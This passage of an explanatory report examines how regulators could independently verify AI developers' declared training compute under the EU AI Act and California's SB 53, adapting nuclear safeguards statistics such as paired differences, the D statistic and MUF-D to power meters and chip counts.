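# Verifying self-reported AI training compute by independent paired measurement

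## What does a developer declare, and what would an independent check measure?

Companies that build large AI models estimate how much computation went into training each one, and some laws impose duties based on that estimate. Verifying it means making a second measurement that the company does not control, then judging whether the two differ by more than honest measurement would produce. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way. A plant's operator declares how much nuclear material it holds, and the inspectors measure some of it themselves and test the differences statistically. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the nuclear plant, AI laboratory or data centre and makes the declaration, and the inspector is whoever measures independently and compares the results.

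An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model examples, compare its predictions with the right answers and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This continues for weeks or months. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition of two numbers stored in the computer's format for fractions. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

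In a worked example in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission assumes that the H100, a widely used AI chip, achieves half of its theoretical peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in practice. This share is called the chip's utilisation. At half the peak rate, one chip would need about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need a little over three weeks.

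Legislators chose this quantity because it roughly tracks what a model can do. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute predicted text better. They add that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas a test of the model has to wait until it is finished. They also say that the figure rises with spending, so a threshold covers rich companies and exempts small ones, and that an outsider could in principle check it from the hardware without seeing the developer's code or data.

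Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as the Commission concedes. Training methods keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and some recent models perform better by using more compute when they answer. These problems matter for deciding where to set a threshold, or whether to have one, but they don't affect whether a declared number is true.

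### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep tracking the total. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at that figure.

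A second duty also applies below the threshold. Erben and colleagues explain that providers of general-purpose models must document the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the authorities on request. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so an open-source developer whose compute count comes out too low may have no documented figure for anyone to test.

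These rules became enforceable only recently. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the general-purpose chapter took effect on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also classify a model on its own initiative if the provider fails to notify it.

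California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, the act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Some further requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

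Both laws rest on self-reporting. In Europe, the provider counts the compute and submits the notification. In California, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that no state law requires them to undergo an audit. That may change, because in September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as combining trust in companies' disclosures with powers for government bodies to verify them. It lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces. A compute threshold can settle that choice only as accurately as the compute can be measured.

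The EU's guidelines set a loose standard of accuracy. A provider may use any method, so long as its estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and the report would still meet the standard. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

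### Agreeing on what to count

Two counts are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and the definitions here are open to considerable interpretation. The European Commission wants providers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments, and training a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation).

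Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to exclusions of this sort because developers can move work into whatever category is exempt. They give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that put the direct cost of its V3 model at under $6 million without counting the cost of training R1, the more powerful model from which V3 was distilled. The same kind of exclusion would lower a FLOP count. Where the rules allow it, the lower figure is lawful, and measurement can't prove it false.

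To save memory, developers often have the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission lets providers leave this repeated work out of the compute they declare. A declaration made on that basis counts model operations, which are those the training algorithm requires. A meter attached to the chips measures hardware operations, which are those the chips execute, including the repeats. The declared and measured figures can therefore differ even when the developer is honest and the inspector has made no error, so the inspector has to correct for the repeated work before comparing them.

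### Low figures and missing ones

Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways a provider could break the rules. It may declare a training run but underreport its compute to avoid the duties that come with crossing the threshold, or it may not declare the run at all.

An undeclared run gives an inspector no reported figure to check, so the inspector must first find the run. That means finding out who owns large clusters of chips, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting employees who come forward. An underreported run has a declared figure and took place on known machines between known dates. Paired measurement is designed to check such figures, and the rest of this discussion is about underreporting. The two cases can overlap, because a developer could declare one run truthfully and train something else on the same chips at the same time. Whether an instrument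 would detect the second run depends on how tightly it bounds the total compute on those chips.

Erben and colleagues propose that regulators require two compute estimates for each declared run, one based on hardware use and the other on the size of the model and its training data. Regulators would treat a mismatch of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This would cost little, but the provider supplies the inputs to both estimates, and Erben and colleagues accept that fraudulent reporting could go undetected. The threshold is also very generous. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP could be declared as 9.9 × 10^24 and still pass. A better criterion needs an inspector's own measurement and some idea of how much honest figures usually differ.

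### Weighing the same crates twice

Suppose a quarry pays a levy by weight. It ships stone in crates of about 50 kg, weighs each crate and declares the weight. An inspector then weighs the same crates on a different scale. The paired difference for each crate is the quarry's declared weight minus the inspector's measurement. The quarry pays less if it declares too little, so the inspector looks for differences well below zero.

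Some difference is inevitable, partly because of random error, which varies from crate to crate with things such as gusts of wind and rounding. The usual measure of its spread is the standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of readings lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. Suppose the quarry's scale has a standard deviation of 0.3 kg and the inspector's has one of 0.4 kg. If their errors are independent, the squares of the standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the paired difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 kg.

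The inspector now has to choose how large a shortfall to flag. At 0.82 kg, or 1.64 standard deviations, an honest crate will trigger the alarm 5% of the time. That 5% is the false alarm probability. The chance of flagging a declaration that really is false, by some given amount, is the detection probability, and with this setting it is only 50% for a crate understated by exactly 0.82 kg, since random error pushes the reading to either side equally often. For a 95% chance the understatement must be another 1.64 standard deviations larger:

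detection floor = (1.64 + 1.64) × 0.5 kg ≈ 1.64 kg

The detection floor is the smallest underreport that the inspector will flag at stated detection and false alarm probabilities. It has no meaning without both. An inspector who wants false alarms on only 1% of correctly declared crates must accept a floor of about 2 kg. Erben and colleagues would like thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If a regulator tested 20 honest declarations a year at a 5% false alarm probability, it would wrongly accuse an average of one company a year.

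Repeating the measurement helps, up to a point. Over 100 crates, the random errors largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the average difference falls to a tenth of its former value, and the floor falls with it to 0.16 kg per crate. A quarry that shaved 0.3 kg off every crate would almost certainly fail the test.

Now suppose the inspector's scale has a systematic error, meaning it reads every crate too heavy or too light by the same unknown amount. Weighing more crates does not reduce this error, because it is the same in every reading. If the error's standard deviation is 0.2 kg, the floors change as follows.

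| Crates weighed | Floor per crate, random error only | Floor per crate, with systematic error added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 kg | 1.77 kg |
| 100 | 0.16 kg | 0.68 kg |
| 10,000 | 0.016 kg | 0.66 kg |

The maladjusted scale hardly matters for one crate, but it is nearly the whole problem for a hundred, and another 9,900 weighings would barely help. The quarry that shaves 0.3 kg off each of 100 crates now has a better than even chance of escaping detection. A reference weight would help the inspector find out how far off the scale is.

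A training run is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one. Thousands of chips running for weeks produce enough readings for momentary fluctuations to average out, but a wrong assumption about how much energy a chip uses per operation distorts every hour of the run in the same direction. The EU's 30% margin cannot be used as a standard deviation here either, because it comes with no figure for how often an honest provider may fall outside it or for how much of the error is systematic. An inspector would need both figures to calculate a detection floor.

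### Where a second figure could come from

Hardware logs, kept by the machines or by the cloud company that rents them out, record which chips ran, for how long and how heavily they were used. Energy readings show how much electricity the chips drew, and an inspector can divide that by the measured energy per operation to estimate the number of operations. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed and the time available gives the site's capacity, the most operations those chips could have executed in that period.

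## How do nuclear inspectors test an operator's figures against their own?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, called safeguards, to check whether countries are keeping civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) describes how a 1971 model agreement divided the work. The plant's operator measures everything and reports the results, and the inspectors remeasure a random sample. If the two sets of figures agree to within measurement error, the agency accepts all of the operator's figures, including those for items it didn't remeasure, and uses them to work out whether any material is missing. If they disagree, the agency investigates why. A disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has diverted material, meaning taken it for undeclared purposes.

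Inspectors can test an operator's figures even when their own are less accurate, as long as the measurements are independent and the inspectors have a sound estimate of how large each party's errors tend to be. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes how operators often analyse a sample of the material in a chemistry laboratory, whereas inspectors often bring a radiation detector to the plant and measure whole items. The detector is usually less accurate than the laboratory analysis.

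### From a declaration to an alarm

An inspection starts from the operator's list, which gives the declared content of every item. The inspector sorts the items into similar groups, draws a random sample from each group, measures the sampled items and calculates the paired difference for each.

Inspectors then test each pair separately. Under the usual rule, given in Burr (2016), they divide the paired difference by the operator's value and raise an alarm if the result is more than three standard deviations above zero. About one in 700 honestly reported items triggers an alarm.

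How many items to draw depends on what a cheat would do. A diverter who wants 8 kg of plutonium from containers that hold 2 kg each needs to empty only four of them, so the sample has to include at least one of those four. The agency's statistical manual, IAEA (1982), gives an approximate formula for the sample size n:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

N is the number of items, x is the amount in each, M is the loss that the inspector wants to detect, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. With 100 containers and a β of 5%, the inspector needs to sample 53. A crude instrument is good enough for this, and the manual mentions tipping a container to check that it weighs roughly what it should. The diverter could instead take half the contents of eight containers. The inspector would then need to sample only 32, but with an instrument that can distinguish a half-full container from a full one.

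A more patient diverter takes a little from every container. No single difference stands out, but most of them lean the same way, and the D statistic adds them up:

D = (N/n) × (sum of the paired differences in the sample)

The factor N/n scales the sample up to the whole group. According to the IAEA manual, D gives the inspector the best possible chance of detecting falsification if an operator alters every item in a group by the same amount. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*, by Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, says the agency's sampling plans assume that only the item tests are used. Because D is better at detecting small biases, the paper studies what it would add and whether the agency could then measure fewer items.

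### How errors accumulate in D

The standard model behind D splits each reading into three parts:

operator's value = true value + operator's systematic error + operator's random error

inspector's value = true value + inspector's systematic error + inspector's random error

The true value disappears in the subtraction, so it doesn't matter that some containers hold more than others. Four errors remain. If they are independent, and about the same size for every item, the variance of D (the square of its standard deviation) is

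σ_D² = N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

Here σ_R² is the sum of the two parties' random variances for a single item, and σ_S² is the sum of their systematic variances. The sample size n divides only σ_R², so measuring more items does not reduce σ_S².

Errors often grow with the amount in the container, and are then better stated as percentages. The variance then also depends on the items' true contents and includes a term for the variation between items. That term is zero if the inspector measures every item. In one of Burr's comparisons, where contents varied by 50%, the percentage model gave a σ_D 15% higher than the simpler formula did.

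Many measurement errors are shared by some of the items measured but not all. In an example in the IAEA manual, two plants measured the same 22 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, one before shipping them and the other on receipt. The sender's total was 3.48 lb of uranium-235 below the receiver's, in a shipment of about 2,116 lb. This difference was smaller than its standard deviation of 3.82 lb, so neither plant had grounds for suspicion. Errors specific to single cylinders accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance. Errors common to all 22 accounted for 59%, and nearly all of the rest came from laboratory analyses that each covered two to five cylinders. Safeguards statisticians call this last kind of error "short-term systematic", meaning that it stays constant within one batch, laboratory or week and then changes.

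With σ_D in hand, the inspector can set the alarm and calculate the floor as in the quarry example. An honest operator's D follows a bell curve centred on zero, and a falsification shifts that curve sideways by the amount falsified. The alarm goes 1.645 standard deviations out for 5% false alarms, and the shifted curve must be centred another 1.645 beyond it for 95% detection:

detection floor = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ_D = 3.29σ_D

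At a false alarm probability of 1%, the multiplier rises to 3.97.

### A store of plutonium

IAEA inspections aim to detect a "significant quantity" of plutonium, which is 8 kg. By the formula above, a floor of 8 kg requires a σ_D of at most about 2.4 kg, which is also the target Burr uses.

Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the inspector remeasures every one. The operator's measurements have random and systematic errors of 0.5% each. The inspector's have a random error of 2% and a systematic error of 1%. All four figures are standard deviations.

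| Error | Calculation | Variance (kg²) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, random | 100 × (2 × 0.005)² | 0.01 |
| Inspector, random | 100 × (2 × 0.02)² | 0.16 |
| Operator, systematic | (200 × 0.005)² | 1.00 |
| Inspector, systematic | (200 × 0.01)² | 4.00 |
| Total | | 5.17 |

σ_D is the square root of 5.17, or about 2.27 kg. This gives a floor of about 7.5 kg, so the inspection only just meets the 8 kg goal.

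Systematic error accounts for 97% of the variance. On a single container, the inspector's random error is twice as large as the systematic error, but over the whole store it contributes only 1/25 as much variance. Random errors are squared and then added, while a systematic error is added up over all 200 kg and then squared. With random error alone, the floor would be about 1.4 kg.

Extra measurements therefore lower the floor very little. An inspector who remeasured only 25 of the containers would have a floor of 7.8 kg against an operator who had taken the same amount from all 100, so measuring the other 75 lowers it by less than 0.4 kg. Halving the inspector's systematic error, perhaps with a better calibration, would lower the floor to 4.9 kg.

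The item tests do somewhat worse than the D test when an operator takes a little from every container. The alarm threshold for a single container is about 140 g. If the operator has removed 80 g from each of 100 containers, 8 kg in all, any given container has roughly a 10% chance of triggering an alarm. There would be at least one alarm about 94% of the time, but also in about 10% of inspections of honest operators. The D test detects the same loss 97% of the time with half as many false alarms.

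The floor also rises with the amount of plutonium. A store with five times as much, measured just as well, would have a floor of about 37 kg, because a 1% systematic error grows in proportion to the amount measured. The IAEA manual gives a similar example, a plant making mixed plutonium and uranium fuel whose main input is 1,536 kg of plutonium. If small falsifications hid an 8 kg loss there, the D test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting it, even with a very large sample.

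Inspectors can reduce systematic error by splitting their samples among several laboratories, so that each laboratory's bias affects only some of the samples. At a uranium fuel plant in the manual, using four laboratories instead of one cut the short-term systematic variance of D by more than half. Splitting the samples cannot reduce any bias the laboratories share.

### Missing material and false records

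D compares two measurements of material that is still there. A diverter could also remove material and leave every record true, and then each remaining item would match its declaration. To detect that, inspectors use material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

The first three terms give the book inventory, which is what the plant should still have, and the last is what the operator actually measures. With perfect measurements and no losses, MUF would be zero. In practice it rarely is, and inspectors test it against its standard deviation, as they do with D.

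A diverter can therefore take material and hope that the error in MUF hides the loss, or falsify the records so that MUF looks correct and hope that the error in D hides the falsification. A diverter can also mix the two strategies. The manual deals with all three cases by combining the statistics as MUF−D.

Each paired difference is still the operator's value minus the inspector's. The plant-wide D adds the differences for beginning inventory and receipts and subtracts those for shipments and ending inventory, as MUF does with the quantities themselves. A negative D then means that the operator's records understate MUF, and subtracting D corrects for this.

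The IAEA manual gives an example that ignores measurement error and assumes inspectors check every item. A plant starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but someone has removed 100.

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| An ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments 20 too high, ending inventory 30 too high | 50 | −50 | 100 |

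MUF−D equals 100 however the diverter divides the loss between the two methods. It is the inspector's own estimate of what is missing, and if the inspector has remeasured everything, it does not depend on the operator's figures.

The variance follows a rule that looks odd at first:

variance of (MUF−D) = variance of D − variance of MUF + 2V₀

The operator's errors enter both MUF and D and cancel in MUF−D, so the variance of MUF is subtracted from that of D. V₀ is the part of MUF's variance due to systematic errors that both parties make, for example because they draw their samples in the same flawed way. D can't reveal these errors because they affect both parties' values equally. They therefore remain in MUF−D, and V₀ is added back. At the mixed-fuel plant, the variance of MUF−D is 27.3 − 10.7 + 4.5 ≈ 21 kg², which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 kg. The floor falls from about 17 kg for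 D alone to about 15 kg for MUF−D, which can also detect diversion when the records haven't been falsified.

None of this helps with material that the operator never shows to the inspector, the nuclear counterpart of an undeclared training run.

### How good is the combined test?

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, treated inspection as a game in which the operator picks the diversion that is hardest to detect and the inspector picks the test. They proved that if the operator falsifies every item in a class by the same amount, MUF−D has the highest detection probability of any test with the same false alarm probability. In one of their examples, with variances of 16 kg² for D and 8.33 kg² for MUF, their formula gives a 56% chance of detecting a 5 kg diversion at a false alarm probability of 5%.

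In their model, the diverter does best by falsifying records to hide the whole amount. Inspectors still need MUF, because without it a diverter would take the material and leave the records true, and D would then raise an alarm no more often than it does for an honest operator.

MUF−D has another advantage, which may matter more in practice. Its variance does not depend on the operator's systematic error, which the inspector may have to take on trust. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that an operator could deliberately exaggerate this error and that the inspector would find the claim hard to refute. In a test on D alone, the exaggeration would raise the alarm threshold and let more cheating go undetected.

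Inspectors still have reasons to run the two tests separately. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic argue that knowing which test raised the alarm gives an inspector an immediate idea of whether to look for false records or missing material. However, the two tests have to share one false alarm probability. If they were independent, each could have only about 2.5% for the pair to stay at 5%. They are not independent, because both use the operator's data. *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)* (Avenhaus, 1981) compared the pair with the optimum test under a fixed limit on the overall false alarm probability. The earlier study found that separate tests can beat MUF−D against some strategies when D's variance is more than twice MUF's.

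Separate tests can miss many diversions that a joint test would detect. *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) compared the separate tests with a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much better the two parties' data fit some amount of diversion than none. When each party's estimate of MUF had a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the operator took 2 kg and hid half of the loss by falsifying records, the separate tests detected the diversion 22% of the time and the likelihood ratio test 61%. When the inspector's standard deviation was four times larger, the rates were 14% and 19%, so the likelihood ratio test helped little when the inspector's measurements were imprecise.

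MUF−D is no longer the best test when there is a series of inspections. A falsified ending inventory becomes the next period's beginning inventory, so false records have to stay consistent with one another. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* (1983) takes this into account and concludes that the best test over several periods is a different combination of MUF and D, with weights that depend on their variances.

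A more serious problem is that falsification can change the shape of the bell curve as well as shift it. If the inspector measures only a sample, and the operator has falsified some items heavily and others not at all, D depends on which items are in the sample. Take the plutonium store again, with four containers emptied and 25 measured. There is a 31% chance that the sample misses all four, in which case D reflects none of the missing plutonium. If the sample includes one of them, scaling up by four turns a 2 kg shortfall into 8 kg. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a 1987 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if they assume a bell curve with the honest operator's standard deviation. The 3.29σ floor is likewise reliable only when the operator has falsified every item by about the same amount or the inspector has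 measured every item.

The IAEA manual allows for this by multiplying the random part of the variance by up to four at the planning stage. In one example, this raises the required sample from 15 items to 37. The item tests also protect against it, since they are good at finding the large falsifications that make D unreliable.

### Where the error figures come from

Every calculation so far assumes that the size of the errors is known. Inspectors estimate it partly by measuring reference standards, whose content they already know, and partly from past paired measurements.

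The usual method for the paired record is Grubbs' estimator. The operator's values vary from item to item because the items really differ and because the operator makes random errors. The same is true of the inspector's values. Only the real differences move both sets of values up and down together, so the covariance, which measures how far they do so, estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting it leaves each party's random error:

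operator's random variance = variance of operator's values − covariance

inspector's random variance = variance of inspector's values − covariance

In an example from the IAEA manual, a laboratory analysed sludge from 18 containers for uranium by two methods. The variances of the results were 3.43 and 5.75, and their covariance was 1.32. Subtracting the covariance from each variance gives estimated error variances of 2.12 and 4.43 for the two methods, or standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.1 percentage points of uranium.

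According to the manual, these estimates are useful only if the measurement errors are large compared with the real differences between items. With few pairs, the covariance can even be negative, which makes no sense as an estimate of real variation. Burr shows this happening in two of three inspection periods, each with four pairs of measurements on drums of uranium oxide powder. A third independent measurement of the same items helps a great deal, because the inspector can then work out each method's random error from the differences between measurements alone, which are unaffected by the real variation between items.

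Systematic error matters most and is harder to estimate. If a bias stays constant throughout an inspection period, the inspector has only one average difference from that period with which to estimate it, however many items they measure. That average combines the operator's and the inspector's biases, and the inspector can separate them only by already knowing one or assuming how they are related.

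Burr simulated how much this matters for planning. The inspector in the simulation needed to measure 22 items to reach the 8 kg goal, but had to estimate that number from past pairs. The typical error was 13 items with four pairs, and still 6 items with 500 pairs from five inspection periods.

Inspectors can instead calculate the errors from the physics of the instrument, but this tends to underestimate them. Bonner and colleagues use the term "dark uncertainty" for the difference between the scatter in real measurements and the smaller scatter that such a calculation predicts. The difference can be large for portable detectors, because conditions vary from plant to plant and the items often differ from those the inspectors used for calibration. One gamma-ray method can achieve a random error below 0.5% in good conditions, but its results for drums of uranium oxide suggest a larger error.

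Another weakness of the paired record is that the operator supplies half of it, which collecting more data cannot fix. If past declarations were false, the estimator will treat the falsifications as measurement error. Suppose the operator of the plutonium store had declared 1% too much in every past period, about 2 kg each time. The manual's estimator assumes that systematic errors average out to zero over time, so this persistent gap would increase its estimate of the systematic error. The estimated σ_D would rise from 2.3 to 3.0 kg and the floor from 7.5 to about 10 kg, above the significant quantity. Falsifications that varied from item to item would similarly inflate the operator's estimated random error.

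Inspectors can check whether the paired differences vary more than the assumed errors allow, but this test is not very sensitive. In the manual's example, the differences for a set of uranium containers passed even though their variance was 64% higher than expected. Reference standards are a better check on the inspector's own instruments, because the operator has no influence over them, but they can't be used to measure the operator's errors. The inspector has to estimate those from experience with similar plants, or else remeasure everything and use MUF−D, which then depends on the operator's errors only where the inspector makes the same ones.

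## Which parts of the nuclear method carry over to computing?

The nuclear method works because four conditions roughly hold at a plant. Both parties measure the same quantity, their errors are independent, past inspections show how large those errors are, and the material stays in place, so anyone can measure it again. Training compute doesn't automatically meet any of these conditions. The right rules and instruments can make some of them hold, but nobody can measure a training run again after it ends.

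| At a nuclear plant | In AI training | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Item: a container of plutonium | A training run, or one day of it on one group of chips | Loosely, because runs are few and unlike one another |
| Operator's measurement: laboratory analysis | Declared FLOP, calculated from the model and its data or from chip-hours | Well |
| Inspector's measurement: radiation detector | Independent estimate from energy, hardware logs or chip counts | Well, if the operator does not supply the inputs |
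| Reference standard: material of known content | A test job with a known number of operations | Well, though a test job is simpler than a training run |
| Significant quantity: 8 kg | The gap between the declared figure and the legal threshold | Partly, because the gap differs for each declaration |
| Physical inventory | Installed chips | Well |
| Book inventory | Chips received, minus those sold or scrapped | Well |
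| MUF | Missing chips | Well for chips, but operations have no equivalent |

The IAEA sets its detection target at a fixed amount of plutonium because a bomb needs roughly that much. In computing, a developer gains from underreporting only if the true total is above a threshold and the declared total is below it. If a developer declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total would have to be five times as high to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold, and a crude check would catch that. If it declares 9 × 10^24, the true total would have to be only 11% higher. An inspector can therefore save the expensive measurements for declarations just under the threshold, although no instrument will distinguish 9.9 × 10^24 from 1.01 × 10^25.

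### Do both parties measure the same thing?

At the plant, the chemist and the inspector both measure grams of plutonium, but an AI developer will usually declare model operations, while an electricity meter registers hardware operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) counts hardware operations because those are what a power meter can detect.

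An inspector could divide the measured total by the ratio of hardware to model operations, but the operator chose that ratio and may be the only one who knows it. If the inspector assumes that no work was repeated, the honest developer in the example seems to have done 50% more computation than it declared. If the inspector accepts a ratio of 1.5 on trust, a developer that repeated nothing could declare 10^25 for a run of 1.5 × 10^25 and hide a third of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests writing a maximum ratio into the rules. The strictest version would forbid repetition, which the paper expects would make training substantially less efficient.

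The type of arithmetic matters too. California's threshold covers integer and floating-point operations, while the EU's covers only floating-point operations, so a run that used some integer arithmetic would have two correct totals. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear arms control, including that definitions and mechanics are annoying but critical. A paired difference is meaningful only if both measurements count the same operations.

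### Are the errors independent, and how large are they?

Whether the two measurements are independent depends on where each party gets its inputs. If the developer calculates its declared compute from logs of chip-hours and utilisation, and the inspector uses the same logs, any mistake in them enters both figures. The mistake cancels when the inspector compares the figures, as shared errors in V₀ do at a nuclear plant, so the figures will agree closely even if both are wrong.

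Kimpson and colleagues point out that the operator controls the hardware containing usage counters and on-chip clocks, and that no tamper-resistant way to read them exists yet. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem because its readings don't pass through the operator's chips or software. Chip counts have a different weakness, because the inspector needs each chip's peak speed to turn a count into a capacity, and that figure normally comes from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues note that a manufacturer could collude with the operator, especially if both are in the same country, and suggest checking the chips against known reference chips.

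Regulators also have no archive of past paired measurements like the one nuclear inspectors use to estimate error variances. They would gain only a few pairs each year, from different chips, number formats and model designs. Even if four pairs were comparable, the true standard deviation could plausibly lie anywhere between about half and nearly four times the value estimated from them.

Test jobs can fill part of the gap, and reference standards are easier to make for computing than for plutonium. Multiplying an M × K table of numbers by a K × N table takes 2MNK operations, so anyone can create a job of known size at almost no cost. Kimpson and colleagues used such jobs to take 240 energy readings of about 1.5 seconds each, or about six minutes in total, covering 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values on a single chip. But a training run also moves data between thousands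 of chips, waits for slow ones and recovers from crashes. Test jobs will therefore tend to underestimate measurement error, as do nuclear inspectors' calculations from the physics of a detector.

### Operations leave nothing to weigh

If two laboratories disagree about a container of plutonium, a third can analyse it a month later, and inspectors can seal it in the meantime. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that if a seal is intact or a camera recording shows no activity, the agency can rely on an earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

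After a training run ends, the developer may still have the code, the data and saved versions of the model, so an inspector could rerun parts of the work. But if no meter was installed during the original run, its measurements can't be taken later. The meter and its records therefore have to be sealed from the start of the run.

The notice that EU law requires providers to give the Commission could leave an inspector time to install meters, but a provider that plans to underreport its compute to stay below the threshold will send none. If regulators attach meters only to notified runs, they will miss the declarations most worth testing. Any data centre large enough for a run above the threshold would therefore need permanent meters.

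Plutonium is also conserved. Apart from slow radioactive decay, any plutonium that comes in must be in the store, in a shipment or missing, and MUF depends on this. Computing capacity, by contrast, is lost whenever a chip sits idle, and even a busy chip rarely reaches its peak speed. If a developer's chips average 50% utilisation, half of their theoretical capacity will be unaccounted for even if the developer has hidden nothing.

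For the same reason, operations have no equivalent of MUF−D, in which the operator's errors cancel out. Without a balance, the inspector has only the comparison and must also estimate the operator's errors.

### The operator can change the conversion factor

A radiation detector relies on constants of nature. An operator can shield a container or put something else in it, but can't change how quickly a given isotope decays. An inspector with a power meter, however, needs to know how much energy one operation takes, which depends on how the operator runs the chips. According to Kimpson and colleagues, it varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the distance the data travels within the machine and the supply voltage. The operator controls all four, and the inspector can't see any of them from outside.

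Nuclear inspectors face a version of this problem with reactors, where they also want to measure a flow. A running reactor emits antineutrinos, particles that pass through any shielding, at a rate that depends on its power and on the mixture of uranium and plutonium in its fuel. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) describes a test for unusual fuel that uses the operator's figure for the power. An operator can weaken the test by misreporting the power, but the false figure has to fit the antineutrino counts, which the inspector controls, and be tailored to the particular irregularity being hidden. Measuring the energy spectrum of the antineutrinos as well would constrain both the power and the fuel, leaving the operator with little or nothing to gain by lying.

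An energy reading for a data centre is ambiguous in the same way as a simple antineutrino count, because a few operations that each use a lot of energy can give the same total as many that each use little. A second measurement, such as the chips' clock speed or voltage, would narrow the range of possibilities if the inspector could obtain it without trusting the operator's hardware.

### A few very large items

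Much of the nuclear method deals with sampling because a fuel plant may have thousands of items. A developer may have only a few runs near a threshold in a year, and an inspector would want to examine all of them. When a group contains only one run, the D statistic is the paired difference for that run. Any error caused by a wrong assumption about the run then enters the result in full, because there are no other items to average over.

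The inspector can create more items by dividing the run by day and by group of chips, but only if the developer breaks down its declared compute the same way. Baker makes the related point that a country that must list its nuclear holdings at every site has to lie in much more detail than one that reports a national total, and a single visit can expose the lie.

Suppose a developer trains for 30 days at a steady rate and omits three of them from its declaration. The inspector's total will be about 11% higher than the declared one, which may well be within the margin of error. With a day-by-day declaration, the inspector would see three days on which the chips drew full power and supposedly did nothing. If the developer instead took 10% off every day, the daily figures would be no more help than the total. Dividing up the run exposes concentrated cheating, as item tests do at a plant, but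 does little against small, uniform reductions if the inspector's error is the same every day.

### Chips are easier to count than operations

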